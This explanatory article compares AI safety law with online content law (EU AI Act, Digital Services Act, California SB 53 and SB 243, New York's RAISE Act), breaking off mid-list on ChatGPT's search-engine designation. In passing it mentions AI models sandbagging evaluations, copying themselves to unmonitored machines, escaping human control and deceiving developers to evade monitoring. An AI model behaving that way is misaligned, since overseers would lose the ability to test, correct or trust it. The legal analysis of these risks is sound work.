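# AI Safety Law and Online Content Law: Where One Ends and the Other Begins

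## Two bodies of law and the AI services they meet

AI safety law and online content law can apply to the same AI product. AI safety law puts duties on the developers of advanced AI models because of what the models can do, such as help someone break into a computer network. Online content law puts duties on online services because of the illegal or harmful material people come across there. The European Union has a statute of each kind. The AI Act dates from 2024, and the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) revised it in July 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, governs social networks, marketplaces, search engines and other online intermediaries. Lawyers and regulators disagree about how the two kinds of law should fit together. Some would keep them apart, some would let content law lead, and some want one assessment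 that covers both model and platform.

The following case shows where the two bodies of law meet. A man uploads a photograph of a colleague to a chatbot and asks for a nude picture of her. The chatbot produces one. He posts it on a social network, whose recommender system (the software that picks what each user sees) shows it to several thousand strangers. In this example, national law forbids both making and sharing the picture. A legislator can intervene at five points to prevent this or limit the damage.

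| Point | What happens | Who could bear a duty |
|---|---|---|
| Training | A developer trains a model that is able to produce such pictures | The developer |
| Release | A company builds the model into a chatbot and opens it to the public, with or without filters | The developer and the chatbot company |
| The answer | The chatbot generates the picture for one person, in private | The chatbot company and the user |
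| The posting | The user uploads the picture to a social network | The user, and the network once it knows |
| The spread | The recommender system shows the picture to other people | The network |

The AI Act's rules for models mostly concern training and release, and the DSA's rules mostly concern posting and spread. The AI service's answer to the man comes between release and posting. EU legislators have written a specific rule for this kind of answer. The July 2026 amendment bans certain practices connected with generating intimate material of people who did not consent, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The ban applies from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). If the man had asked for a forged invoice or a defamatory article, the more general rules would have to cover the answer.

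### Model, system and service

An AI model is the trained network, in practice a very large file of numbers and the code that runs it. It does little more than turn an input into an output. To become a system, it needs further components, such as a user interface, according to Recital 97 of the AI Act (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu). Recitals are the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law. They guide interpretation but create no duties by themselves. The AI system is the usable product, which in the opening case is the chatbot with its text box, filters and store of past conversations. The service is access to that product, which the company offers over the internet, on request, to anyone with an account.

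One company may supply all three, or three companies may supply one each, so the AI Act sets separate duties for each role. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the definitions page of its online edition of the Act, defines a "provider" as whoever develops a system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A "downstream provider" builds a model into a system, whether the model is its own or someone else's. Under Recital 97, a company that puts its own model into its own chatbot and sells only the chatbot has still placed the model on the market, so it has the duties for models as well as those for systems. The recital exempts a model that a company uses purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

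Engineers use these terms less precisely than lawyers do. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), a survey of existing definitions, notes that "model" originally meant a representation of an outside phenomenon, and that a current large language model is not obviously a model of anything. Article 3 of the statute, as adopted in 2024, defines "AI system" and "general-purpose AI model" but not "AI model" on its own.

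A general-purpose AI model displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into many different products. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single additions, multiplications and the like) and it can generate language. A slimmed-down version also counts if the larger model it was made from met the test, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) on the law firm blog Technology's Legal Edge.

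### Why content law starts from the intermediary

Content law developed around companies that carry what other people have written. A web host or social network stores far more than its staff could read before publication. If the company were liable for every item from the moment of upload, it would have reason to delete anything doubtful or stop accepting uploads. The EU's 2000 directive on electronic commerce therefore exempted such companies from liability under certain conditions. The European Parliament and Council kept those exemptions in the DSA, reasoning that they had allowed many new services to emerge and grow. The person who supplied the illegal material remains primarily responsible for it.

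The DSA applies only to intermediary services, of which there are three types. A "mere conduit" transmits information, as an internet access provider does. A "caching" service keeps temporary copies to speed up transmission. A "hosting" service stores information "provided by, and at the request of," a user. Hosts that also disseminate what they store to the public are online platforms. "The public" means a potentially unlimited number of people, so email and private messaging do not count as dissemination to the public. Online search engines are defined separately as intermediary services that let users search, in principle, all websites.

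Article 6 exempts a host from liability for illegal material that a user has stored, as long as the host does not know about the material. Once it knows, it must act quickly to remove the material or block access. A general awareness that some users store illegal material does not count as knowledge. A host that searches for illegal material in good faith does not lose the exemption by doing so (Article 7), and no authority may impose a general duty to monitor everything (Article 8).

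Recital 18 limits the exemption to companies that handle users' information neutrally, by technical and automatic processing. The exemption does not apply if a company plays an active role that gives it knowledge of the information or control over it, or if the company provided the information itself. The social network in the opening case is plainly a host, but the chatbot is harder to classify because the user supplied the photograph and the instruction, while the company's model generated the pixels of the new picture. Legislators finished the text of the DSA in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and included no rule about generated answers.

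The AI Act was adopted two years after the Digital Services Act. According to the recital reproduced on the European Commission's *Recital 119* page, AI systems may be intermediary services or parts of them. For example, a chatbot that searches, in principle, all websites and combines what it finds into a single answer can serve as an online search engine. This example leaves open how to classify a chatbot that answers from its training alone.

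### What the DSA requires

The duties accumulate as a service becomes larger or more public. Article 16 requires every host to run a notice-and-action mechanism through which anyone can report specific items as illegal. A proper notice contains a reasoned explanation, the exact electronic location of the item, the sender's name and email address (except in cases of child sexual abuse), and a statement of good faith. If a diligent host could see from the notice, without a detailed legal examination, that the item is illegal, the host has knowledge under Article 6, and its exemption depends on what it does next. The host must also tell the sender what it decided and give reasons to the user whose material it restricts.

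In the opening case, the colleague can use this mechanism against the post because the post has an address. She can do very little about the copy in the man's private chat, because she has no way of knowing that it exists or where it is.

"Illegal content" in the DSA means information that breaks EU law or the law of a member state, whatever the subject of that law. Examples in the recitals include hate speech, terrorist content, the sharing of private images without consent, counterfeit goods and illegal offers of holiday lets. The DSA does not make anything illegal that was legal before.

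The top layer is for services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Under Article 33, the Commission must adjust this threshold to keep it at a tenth if the population rises or falls by five per cent or more. The European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026) explains that the law uses size because the services with the widest reach can affect their users the most. A service enters the layer when the Commission designates it as a very large online platform or very large online search engine, and its extra duties begin four months after the Commission notifies it. It leaves after a full year below the threshold. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026) counts 28 such services, including ChatGPT since 31 August 2026.

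Article 34 obliges these companies to assess the "systemic risks" that stem from the design, functioning or use of their service. They must do so at least once a year, and also before they introduce a feature that is likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Four categories are compulsory:

- the dissemination of illegal content;
- negative effects on fundamental rights, among them privacy, free expression, non-discrimination and the rights of the child;
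- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security;
- negative effects in relation to gender-based violence, public health and minors, and serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being.

The second, third and fourth categories cover much more than illegal material. A company must consider how its recommender system, moderation, terms of use, advertising and data handling affect each of them. It must also consider whether outsiders manipulate the service, for instance with fake accounts.

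Article 35 then requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks that the company has found, and the company must consider how those measures affect fundamental rights. The company can choose from a long list of examples, such as redesigning a feature, handling notices faster, testing and changing its algorithms, or putting visible labels on generated images that could pass for real. Under Article 37, the company must also pay for an independent audit of its compliance once a year. The auditor may not have sold the company other services on the same matters in the previous twelve months, may not audit it for more than ten consecutive years, and may not take a fee that depends on the result. The auditor's opinion is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". After either of the last two, the company has a month to set out what it will change or justify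 why it will not.

### What the AI Act requires of general-purpose models

The AI Act resembles product safety law more than media law. Much of it concerns AI systems. It bans some practices, sets requirements for "high-risk" uses such as recruitment and policing, and obliges providers to mark synthetic text and images in a machine-readable form. A separate chapter requires every provider of a general-purpose model to draw up technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Only providers of models "with systemic risk" have heavier duties.

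Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, find three elements in the definition of "systemic risk" in Article 3(65) of the EU AI Act. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. And it must be able to spread at scale "across the value chain", from the model into the products that companies build with it.

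The second element is the most difficult, because high-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the ones recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The standard therefore moves with the state of the art. What "specific" means is also open to argument. Hacker and colleagues distinguish three readings:

- A whole category of risk, such as help with cyberattacks, must be peculiar to the most advanced models. Almost nothing would pass this test, since older models pose the same kinds of risk in milder form.
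- The level of risk must be markedly higher in the most advanced models than in others. Help with making a biological weapon would qualify if the newest models gave an attacker much more of it than older ones.
- The capability must be present in the most advanced models, even if lesser models share it. Ordinary text and image generation would then be enough, and so would the false statements and biased outputs that come with them.

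The three would prefer a more open definition, but they conclude that the second reading is the one that fits the law. It matches the Act's definition of risk as probability combined with severity, and the Commission's guidelines treat high-impact capabilities as something beyond generic text or image production. The July 2025 Code of Practice, which providers can follow to show compliance, also supports this reading with its short list of specified risks.

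A regulator cannot easily measure any of this from outside, so the Act sets a numerical threshold. Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a hundred times the Commission's figure for a general-purpose model. The threshold is unchanged in the European Commission's *Article 51*, a page that incorporates the amendments of July 2026, but the Commission has had it under review and can change it by delegated act (a kind of secondary legislation). Article 52, in the copy published by the law firm Hannes Snellman, requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

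A provider may challenge the presumption by trying to show, on the basis of the model's capabilities, that it presents no systemic risk, as Technology's Legal Edge explains. Hacker and colleagues go somewhat further, suggesting that a highly capable model with near-perfect safeguards might not belong in the class, since capability is necessary for systemic risk but not enough on its own. The wording of Article 51 is stricter, because it makes high-impact capabilities sufficient for classification.

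Classification gives the provider four duties, listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*. The provider must evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level that may come from developing, selling or using the model. It must keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It must also protect the model and the hardware it runs on against intruders. Article 55 has no equivalent of the DSA's yearly independent audit.

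### Two meanings of "systemic risk"

The DSA and the AI Act both use the term "systemic risk" for what they regulate at the top level, but they specify it differently, and a company could easily and wrongly assume that one assessment would do for both. The DSA lists four categories of risk without defining the term, while Article 3 of the AI Act defines it without listing risks. The CMPF, a research centre for media freedom at the European University Institute, draws this contrast and adds that the AI Act's duties fall "upstream", on developers, at some distance from what happens when content circulates.

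Reach matters under both laws, but in different directions. Hacker and colleagues call the spread relevant to the DSA "horizontal", meaning that something passes from user to user across one service. The spread relevant to the AI Act is "vertical", from a model down into the services and applications that rely on it. Suppose a model has a flaw that lets anyone get it to write working malicious software. If two hundred companies have built products on that model, the flaw may spread vertically to all of those products, even if each has only a few thousand customers and no platform is involved. A false rumour about a polling station spreads horizontally when a person types it and ten million others see it on one network, even if no AI model wrote it.

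The thresholds follow the same division. Whether a service enters the DSA's top layer depends on its number of users, while whether a model enters the AI Act's depends, in the first instance, on the number of operations used to train it. A very popular service that runs on a modest model can therefore meet only the DSA threshold, and a very capable model that only a few laboratories use can meet only the AI Act's. The European Commission describes systemic risks under the AI Act as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models "at any given point in time", or from others with an equivalent impact. Hacker and colleagues call this a "moving target", because a model might drop out of the class when better ones appear, even if people go on using it exactly as before. Under the DSA, by contrast, a platform keeps its status as long as its user numbers stay above the threshold.

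The two laws also differ in purpose. The AI Act's definition requires a significant impact on the EU market, which the DSA does not. A narrow reading of this condition would limit the AI Act to economic damage. Hacker and colleagues argue for a broader reading, in which the EU market is a legal order that includes fundamental rights, but they concede that the wording does not settle the matter.

The picture in the opening case shows how much the two meanings can differ. If such pictures circulate widely on a very large platform, they fall under the DSA's first category as illegal content and its fourth as gender-based violence. Under the AI Act, as Hacker and colleagues read it, the same pictures probably do not amount to a systemic risk, because image models far from the frontier can produce them too. The AI Act can still apply to them, since its new ban covers AI practices whether or not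 the model is advanced. The two laws also connect directly when a model is part of a designated platform or search engine, because managing risks under the DSA is then presumed to fulfil the corresponding duties under the AI Act (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 118*).

### The British and American laws

The United Kingdom's Online Safety Act of 2023 is a content law. It covers search services and "user-to-user" services, where one user can encounter content from another. Providers of these services must assess and reduce the risks from illegal content and content harmful to children. The regulator Ofcom enforces the Act and can fine providers up to £18 million or ten per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

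California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, is a safety law. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and requires them to report critical safety incidents to the state. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a US federal law of 1996, mainly protects online services and imposes almost no duties on them. American courts may not treat a service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided, with exceptions that include federal criminal law and intellectual property. The protection does not cover material that the service itself helped to create or develop, so an American court considering a chatbot's answer must decide whose words they are, much as a European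 court must.

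## The case for a separate law on the safety of AI models

Supporters of a separate safety law begin with harms that can occur without anyone publishing anything. A chatbot could explain to one user, in a private conversation, how to make a pathogen more infectious. A model could find the weak points in a hospital's network and write software to exploit them. During a developer's internal tests, a model could copy itself to an unmonitored machine, or an intruder could steal the model. The DSA's main tools do not reach such cases. A notice requires someone to have seen a specific item and to give its exact electronic location, and changing a recommender system helps only if content is spreading. *AI Act and DSA* (Karathanasis, 2025) names two risks that the DSA does not fully address because they come from the model itself: misalignment, in which a model pursues ends its developers did not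 intend, and the help a model can give with harmful acts.

Action against these harms also has to come earlier. Removing a defamatory post after a day still keeps most potential readers from seeing it. No later step can limit the harm of a biological attack in this way, and a developer that has let anyone download a model cannot recall the copies. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* therefore places much of the safety work before release. Its safety and security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), requires developers that sign up to finish a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market. The developer must identify the systemic risks, analyse each one and decide whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment from the first step. It must also run shorter tests at set points during development,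 for instance whenever training has used a certain amount of computing power.

Such assessments need people whom a content regulator would not normally employ. The Code suggests that evaluators have a doctorate or equivalent experience relevant to the risk, a published evaluation method of their own, or three years' work in the field. It gives at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations. Evaluators should have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, because a refusal can hide what the model can do. They must be at least as good at drawing out its abilities as the people likely to misuse it, and guard against "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately underperforms in a test. A content moderator, by contrast, has to know national law, slang and local politics.

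Defenders of free speech are most drawn to the argument that a law confined to these harms need not judge opinions. An evaluator can measure how much further an amateur gets toward a weapon with the model than without it, and the result does not depend on whether the model's output was false, hateful or in bad taste. The argument is especially strong in the United States, where courts have blocked several state laws on online content as restrictions on speech.

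A narrow law also burdens few companies. The chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the EU chapter say in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu that the chapter concerns only companies whose models are among the most capable available in the EU, such as OpenAI's o3. It does not apply to a firm that runs a discussion forum or builds a customer-service bot on someone else's model.

### How the EU arrived at separation

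The EU arrived at this division while negotiating the AI Act. In June 2023 the European Parliament wanted developers of generative models to design them so that they would not produce illegal content, which would have put a content duty directly on the developers. The political agreement of December 2023 introduced the category of "systemic risk" instead, as *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* recounts. Legislators were moving the statute away from content, but the article points out that they copied the new chapter's structure from the DSA, a content law, with basic duties for everyone and heavier ones for the top tier.

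The AI Act still addresses some content risks. Recital 110, which explains what systemic risks may include, is broadly worded. Its opening, quoted in Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First Draft of the General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), covers "any actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" in a number of fields. The recital goes on to major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes and the dissemination of "illegal, false, or discriminatory content". It adds that the risks grow with a model's reach as well as its capabilities, then lists concerns from international discussions, including weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, bias, disinformation and privacy. According to *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025), legislators took the recital almost entirely from the Hiroshima Code of Conduct, a set of international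 commitments for developers of advanced AI. Caroli worked on the Act as a European Parliament staffer.

A recital creates no duties, and the Act left it largely to the Code of Practice to set how much of this list companies would be expected to act on. Independent experts drafted the Code in three rounds, with comments from nearly 1,000 participants. The Code's main list of risks became shorter with each draft.

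| Version | Main list of risks | Illegal content, sexual images and discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Discrimination is on the main list. The treatment of sexual images is an open question |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; loss of human oversight; large-scale manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination | Discrimination stays. Illegal content and sexual images are "additional" risks to consider |
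| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; loss of control; harmful manipulation | All are on an optional list |
| Final text, July 2025 | The same four | All are examples to draw on when looking for further risks |

The six entries in the first row come from DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft*. In its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) survey on that draft, the EU AI Office asked how the list should deal with AI-generated child sexual abuse material and nonconsensual intimate images. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, already thought the list gave too much weight to severe dangers with little evidence behind them, and wanted more room for existing harms to fundamental rights (CDT, 2024).

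The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) answered the survey question by putting both kinds of image in the secondary group. It also set out the criteria used to choose the main risks: a risk should feature in major international frameworks, a model's provider should be able to assess it, and earlier work should show that assessment is feasible. These criteria do not obviously exclude sexual images, since a developer can test whether its model will produce them. The draft also moved automated AI research from its own entry into the one on loss of human oversight.

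The largest change came in March 2025, when the drafters moved discrimination off the main list and relabelled the secondary risks as optional. A developer had to define levels of severity for each risk on the main list and say which level would be unacceptable, but could choose whether to do so for the others. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) quotes the drafters' explanation that the optional risks were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". Lazaro Cabrera and her co-authors suspected a less principled motive, and report that a participant at a workshop on the draft spoke of cutting requirements on AI companies so that Europe would not miss out on innovation. Both explanations could be true, because a drafter under pressure to shorten a list will naturally begin with the entries that another law seems to cover.

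### The four specified risks and the way back for the others

The final Code requires every signatory with a model in the top tier to assess four "specified systemic risks":

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model enables attacks or accidents, for example by making a weapon much easier for a malicious person to design, obtain or use.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
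- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for example by finding software flaws automatically.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables someone to distort the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or powerful decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personal targeting.

Manipulation fits the theory less well than the other three. It can happen in a private conversation over many turns, so it need not involve publication. But an evaluator who tests for it has to decide where persuasion ends and manipulation begins, and that is a judgement about speech. The claim that a safety law can leave speech alone is therefore only partly true of the EU's law.

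*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) calls the four risks a mandatory floor, because the Code also has a second track for finding other risks. Measure 2.1 and Appendix 1 set out the procedure. To illustrate it with the opening case of the nude picture, suppose that the chatbot's developer has a model in the top tier.

1. The developer compiles a list of risks that could stem from its model. It must draw on five broad types (public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole) and on the Code's examples, which include non-consensual intimate images. It must also take into account relevant information from the AI Office and reports of past incidents.
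2. It examines the nature and sources of each risk. Relevant questions include how fast the harm occurs, whether anyone can reverse it, how many people use the model and how easily they can remove its safeguards.
3. It decides which risks are systemic by checking each one against the three elements of the AI Act's definition.

If Hacker and colleagues read the definition correctly, the picture will probably fail at the third step, and the chapter then requires nothing further. If it passes, the developer has to write scenarios for it, evaluate the model against them and decide whether the risk is acceptable, as it does for biological weapons. The final text is still stricter than the March draft because looking for other risks is no longer optional, as CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, also notes. But the developer makes the first judgement and has an interest in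 keeping the list short.

Signing the Code is voluntary. A company that does not sign must show by other means that it meets its duties under the AI Act. Even for signatories, following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance.

### California's SB 53

California's AI safety law, SB 53, is confined more narrowly to catastrophe than the EU's. The state legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. He signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

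California's SB 53 applies to any "frontier developer", defined as a person who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, an unofficial copy in an archive of AI laws). The count includes later fine-tuning and other modifications, so a developer can cross the threshold by improving an existing model. The heaviest duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue, including that of their affiliates. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that the law covers about five to eight companies.

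The definition of "catastrophic risk" has two parts, and a risk must satisfy both. The first concerns scale. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute materially, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage. The second part concerns what the model does in that incident:

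- it gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- it carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

Summaries of the law can obscure this structure. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, for example, lists the casualty figure beside the three kinds of conduct, as if any one of the four were enough. Under the statute's wording, a model that helps with a weapon capable of injuring ten people does not pose a catastrophic risk. The second kind of conduct also has a condition about human oversight, so it excludes an attack in which a criminal gang directs a model step by step through a break-in. The EU Code covers large-scale attacks that a model enables, whether or not a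 person is in charge. SB 53 also has no counterpart to the Code's category of harmful manipulation.

The law moves still further from regulating speech by excluding risks that come from information already publicly accessible in substantially similar form. A model that repeats a chapter of a chemistry textbook therefore falls outside the definition. The public source cannot itself be a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose model), so a developer cannot excuse its own chatbot by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same answer. The exclusion focuses the law on what a model adds to existing knowledge. But a model may combine a hundred public fragments into a plan that no public source contains, and a court may have to decide whether that plan is "substantially similar" to the fragments.

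SB 53 works mainly through disclosure. A large frontier developer must publish a framework that explains how it identifies dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors and secures its models against theft. It must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new version and the reasons for the change. When it releases a model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments. Smaller frontier developers must publish only basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them.

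The law also applies inside the laboratory. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they set. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours to a suitable authority if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. One type of reportable incident involves no injury. It occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Content law does not apply to such an incident because there is no user, audience or post. Employees who assess these risks are the most likely to see one, and the statute protects them from retaliation if they report a serious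 danger.

Only the state's Attorney General can sue for penalties, which may not exceed $1 million per violation. The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, so smaller ones have duties but don't face these penalties. A large developer can be penalized for breaking its own framework, but the statute sets no level of risk at which the developer must withhold a model. The EU Code is more demanding on this point because its pre-release process includes a judgement that the risks are acceptable.

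### Companion chatbots, New York and federal law

California addressed harm to individual users in a separate statute, SB 243, which Newsom signed two weeks after SB 53. It covers chatbots that sustain a human-like social relationship with their users. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could be misled, and must have a protocol for users who express thoughts of suicide. At least every three hours, they must remind users they know to be minors to take a break and that they are not talking to a person. People injured by a violation can sue for damages, which SB 53 does not allow. The two statutes fit a wider pattern described by the law firm ZwillGen (2025), in which some states consider parallel bills for frontier models and for uses such as companion chatbots.

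Of the two Californian laws, SB 53 applies based on computing power and revenue, while SB 243 applies based on what the product does. A small company that runs a companion chatbot on a modest model has duties only under SB 243. A laboratory that trains a frontier model and keeps it for internal research has duties only under SB 53. OpenAI or Google could come under both for a single product, but SB 53 would cover whether the model could contribute to a disaster, and SB 243 would cover how the chatbot treats users such as lonely teenagers. This is the clearest working example of separation, though it separates catastrophe from harm to users rather than safety from content. SB 243 also regulates what a chatbot says, including sexually explicit material for minors.

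New York has moved toward the Californian model. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the first version of the state's RAISE Act had a narrower standard for harm than SB 53, because the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. That version also prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that removed this prohibition and replaced much of the bill with provisions close to SB 53's. The amended Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeated violations, and the duties begin on 1 January 2027.

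Federal law could displace all three statutes. SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and it lets developers meet its incident-reporting rules by following an equivalent, state-approved federal standard. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But an executive order alone cannot repeal a state statute, and Congress had not passed a law overriding these three by October 2026.

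### Fundamental rights and the short list

Critics accept that weapons and loss of control belong in a safety law, but they object to leaving so much else out. In March 2025 civil society groups wrote to the Commission's Executive Vice-President, Henna Virkkunen, to protest that the third draft of the Code made measures on fundamental rights, child sexual abuse material and intimate images voluntary (CDT, *Civil society's urgent warning*, 2025).

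Their legal argument rests on the AI Act's wording. The definition of systemic risk mentions fundamental rights alongside public health and security, and Recital 110 ties risk to reach as well as capability. CDT complains that the drafters added a second condition, so that a model must first cross the threshold for the top tier and each risk must then also come from the model's most advanced abilities. A model with very many users can do extensive damage with ordinary abilities.

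The critics also point to causes that only a developer can remove. Outside researchers found child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset used to train image models, but they could do so only because the dataset was open, and most training data is not. Lazaro Cabrera and her co-authors argue that the developer is therefore often the only party able to find and delete such material. A company that builds a product on the finished model cannot clean data it has never seen, and the third draft did not require developers to tell such companies what checks they had made.

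Discrimination is another problem for the argument from unpublished harm. When a recruitment tool rejects an applicant because of her dialect, nobody has published anything either. Hacker and colleagues describe how a single widely used model can carry the same bias into hiring, lending and content moderation. CDT cites research in which larger models showed more prejudice against African-American English, even though they understood it better. If that result holds for the newest models, discrimination, like help with weapons, can increase with capability. The absence of publication shows why a safety law is needed, but it doesn't by itself explain why the list has only four items.

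The drafters' explanation was that other laws protect these rights. For the recruitment tool this is a fair answer, since the AI Act has requirements for high-risk systems. CDT doubts that it works in general:

| Other law | CDT's reason for thinking it insufficient |
|---|---|
| AI Act rules for systems | They depend on the product's use, and the builder of a system may be unable to correct a fault in the model underneath |
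| General Data Protection Regulation | Whether it applies to a given model is a case-by-case question |
| Digital Services Act | Risk assessment is compulsory only for very large platforms and search engines, so the developer must also run one |
| Digital Markets Act | It covers only designated "gatekeeper" companies and requires no assessment of fundamental rights |

Two later developments have strengthened the drafters' position. ChatGPT is now a designated service under the DSA, so its operator has to assess risks to fundamental rights, and the AI Act now prohibits certain practices connected with non-consensual intimate images. But these measures cover only one company's service and one kind of harm. Neither gives developers without a large platform a general duty to check their training data for bias or illegal material.

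That omission is hard to defend on grounds of free expression or expertise. Removing abuse images from a dataset requires no judgement about anyone's opinions, and the developer's engineers are best placed to do it. A legislator could add a duty to remove these images to a safety law, require developers to pass the results on to companies that build on the model, and still leave posts and platforms to content law.

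## The case for regulating AI services through online content law

Supporters of a content-law approach point out that people ask chatbots about a rash, a tenancy agreement or a candidate for mayor, and read the answers much as they used to read search results. Abiri (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Media*, groups chatbots with search engines and social networks as "digital media platforms". They all use algorithms to shape what people see and depend on very large stores of data, and a few global companies dominate them. By personalising what they show, they can confirm what users already believe, and they also reduce the influence of local gatekeepers such as newspapers. Abiri warns that treating generative AI as wholly new could repeat the mistake that left search engines and social media unregulated for decades.

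Usage figures support the comparison. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, cite data showing that ChatGPT runs a web search for 46 per cent of queries. It sent users to news websites 25 million times between January and May 2025, against 1 million a year earlier. Visits to health information websites have fallen by 31 per cent since June 2024. Lorente and Gardhouse attribute this to ChatGPT, though the fall alone cannot show where the visitors went. They also point out that users have less reason to compare sources when they get a single fluent answer than when an older search engine gives them a list of links.

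The DSA already has tools for services of this kind, including yearly risk assessments, outside audits and access for researchers. The AI Act's duties on systemic risk apply to the model, and a company can meet them without anyone examining how the finished chatbot responds to a suicidal user. Marco Bassini of Tilburg University sees content law as a way to fill this gap in *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT*, published in Il Sole 24 Ore. Under the DSA, the Commission could require measures in the application itself, such as an emergency mechanism for users in immediate danger.

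Content law also applies regardless of the model's size. A chatbot can give bad medical advice whether its training took 10^23 operations or 10^26. A company also cannot leave the DSA's top tier by switching to a smaller model.

Abiri's argument supports the DSA only in part. Abiri criticizes the AI Act on the grounds that managing measurable risks neither builds public trust nor changes the commercial incentive to keep people engaged. But the DSA's heaviest duties also require companies to assess and mitigate risks. The DSA's advantage is that it names risks such as harm to civic discourse and media pluralism, and lets outsiders check a company's account of them.

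### How ChatGPT became a search engine in law

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, bringing a generative AI service into the DSA's top layer for the first time. The threshold is an average of 45 million monthly users in the EU, and search engines must publish their average at least every six months. OpenAI launched ChatGPT's search feature in October 2024 and reported an average of 120.4 million monthly EU users for it over the six months to 30 September 2025.

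The Commission took another ten months to act on that figure. In October 2025 it said it was assessing the new information, and that large AI models could fall under the DSA if a company integrated them into a service that already had the status. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* reported that the Commission hoped to finish its assessment in the first quarter of 2026. By the time it finished, OpenAI had declared an average of 159.1 million search users for the six months to March 2026, according to Hajdari's *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*.

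Both numbers come from OpenAI. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) points out that the Commission publishes such counts without endorsing the method. The exact count hardly matters, because the declared figure is three and a half times the threshold. The search category included only two other services, Google Search with 364 million declared users and Microsoft's Bing with 119 million.

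The legal basis is Article 3(j) of the DSA, which Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* quotes in full. A search engine is an intermediary service with three features:

- users can enter a query on any subject, in the form of a keyword, a voice request, a phrase or other input;
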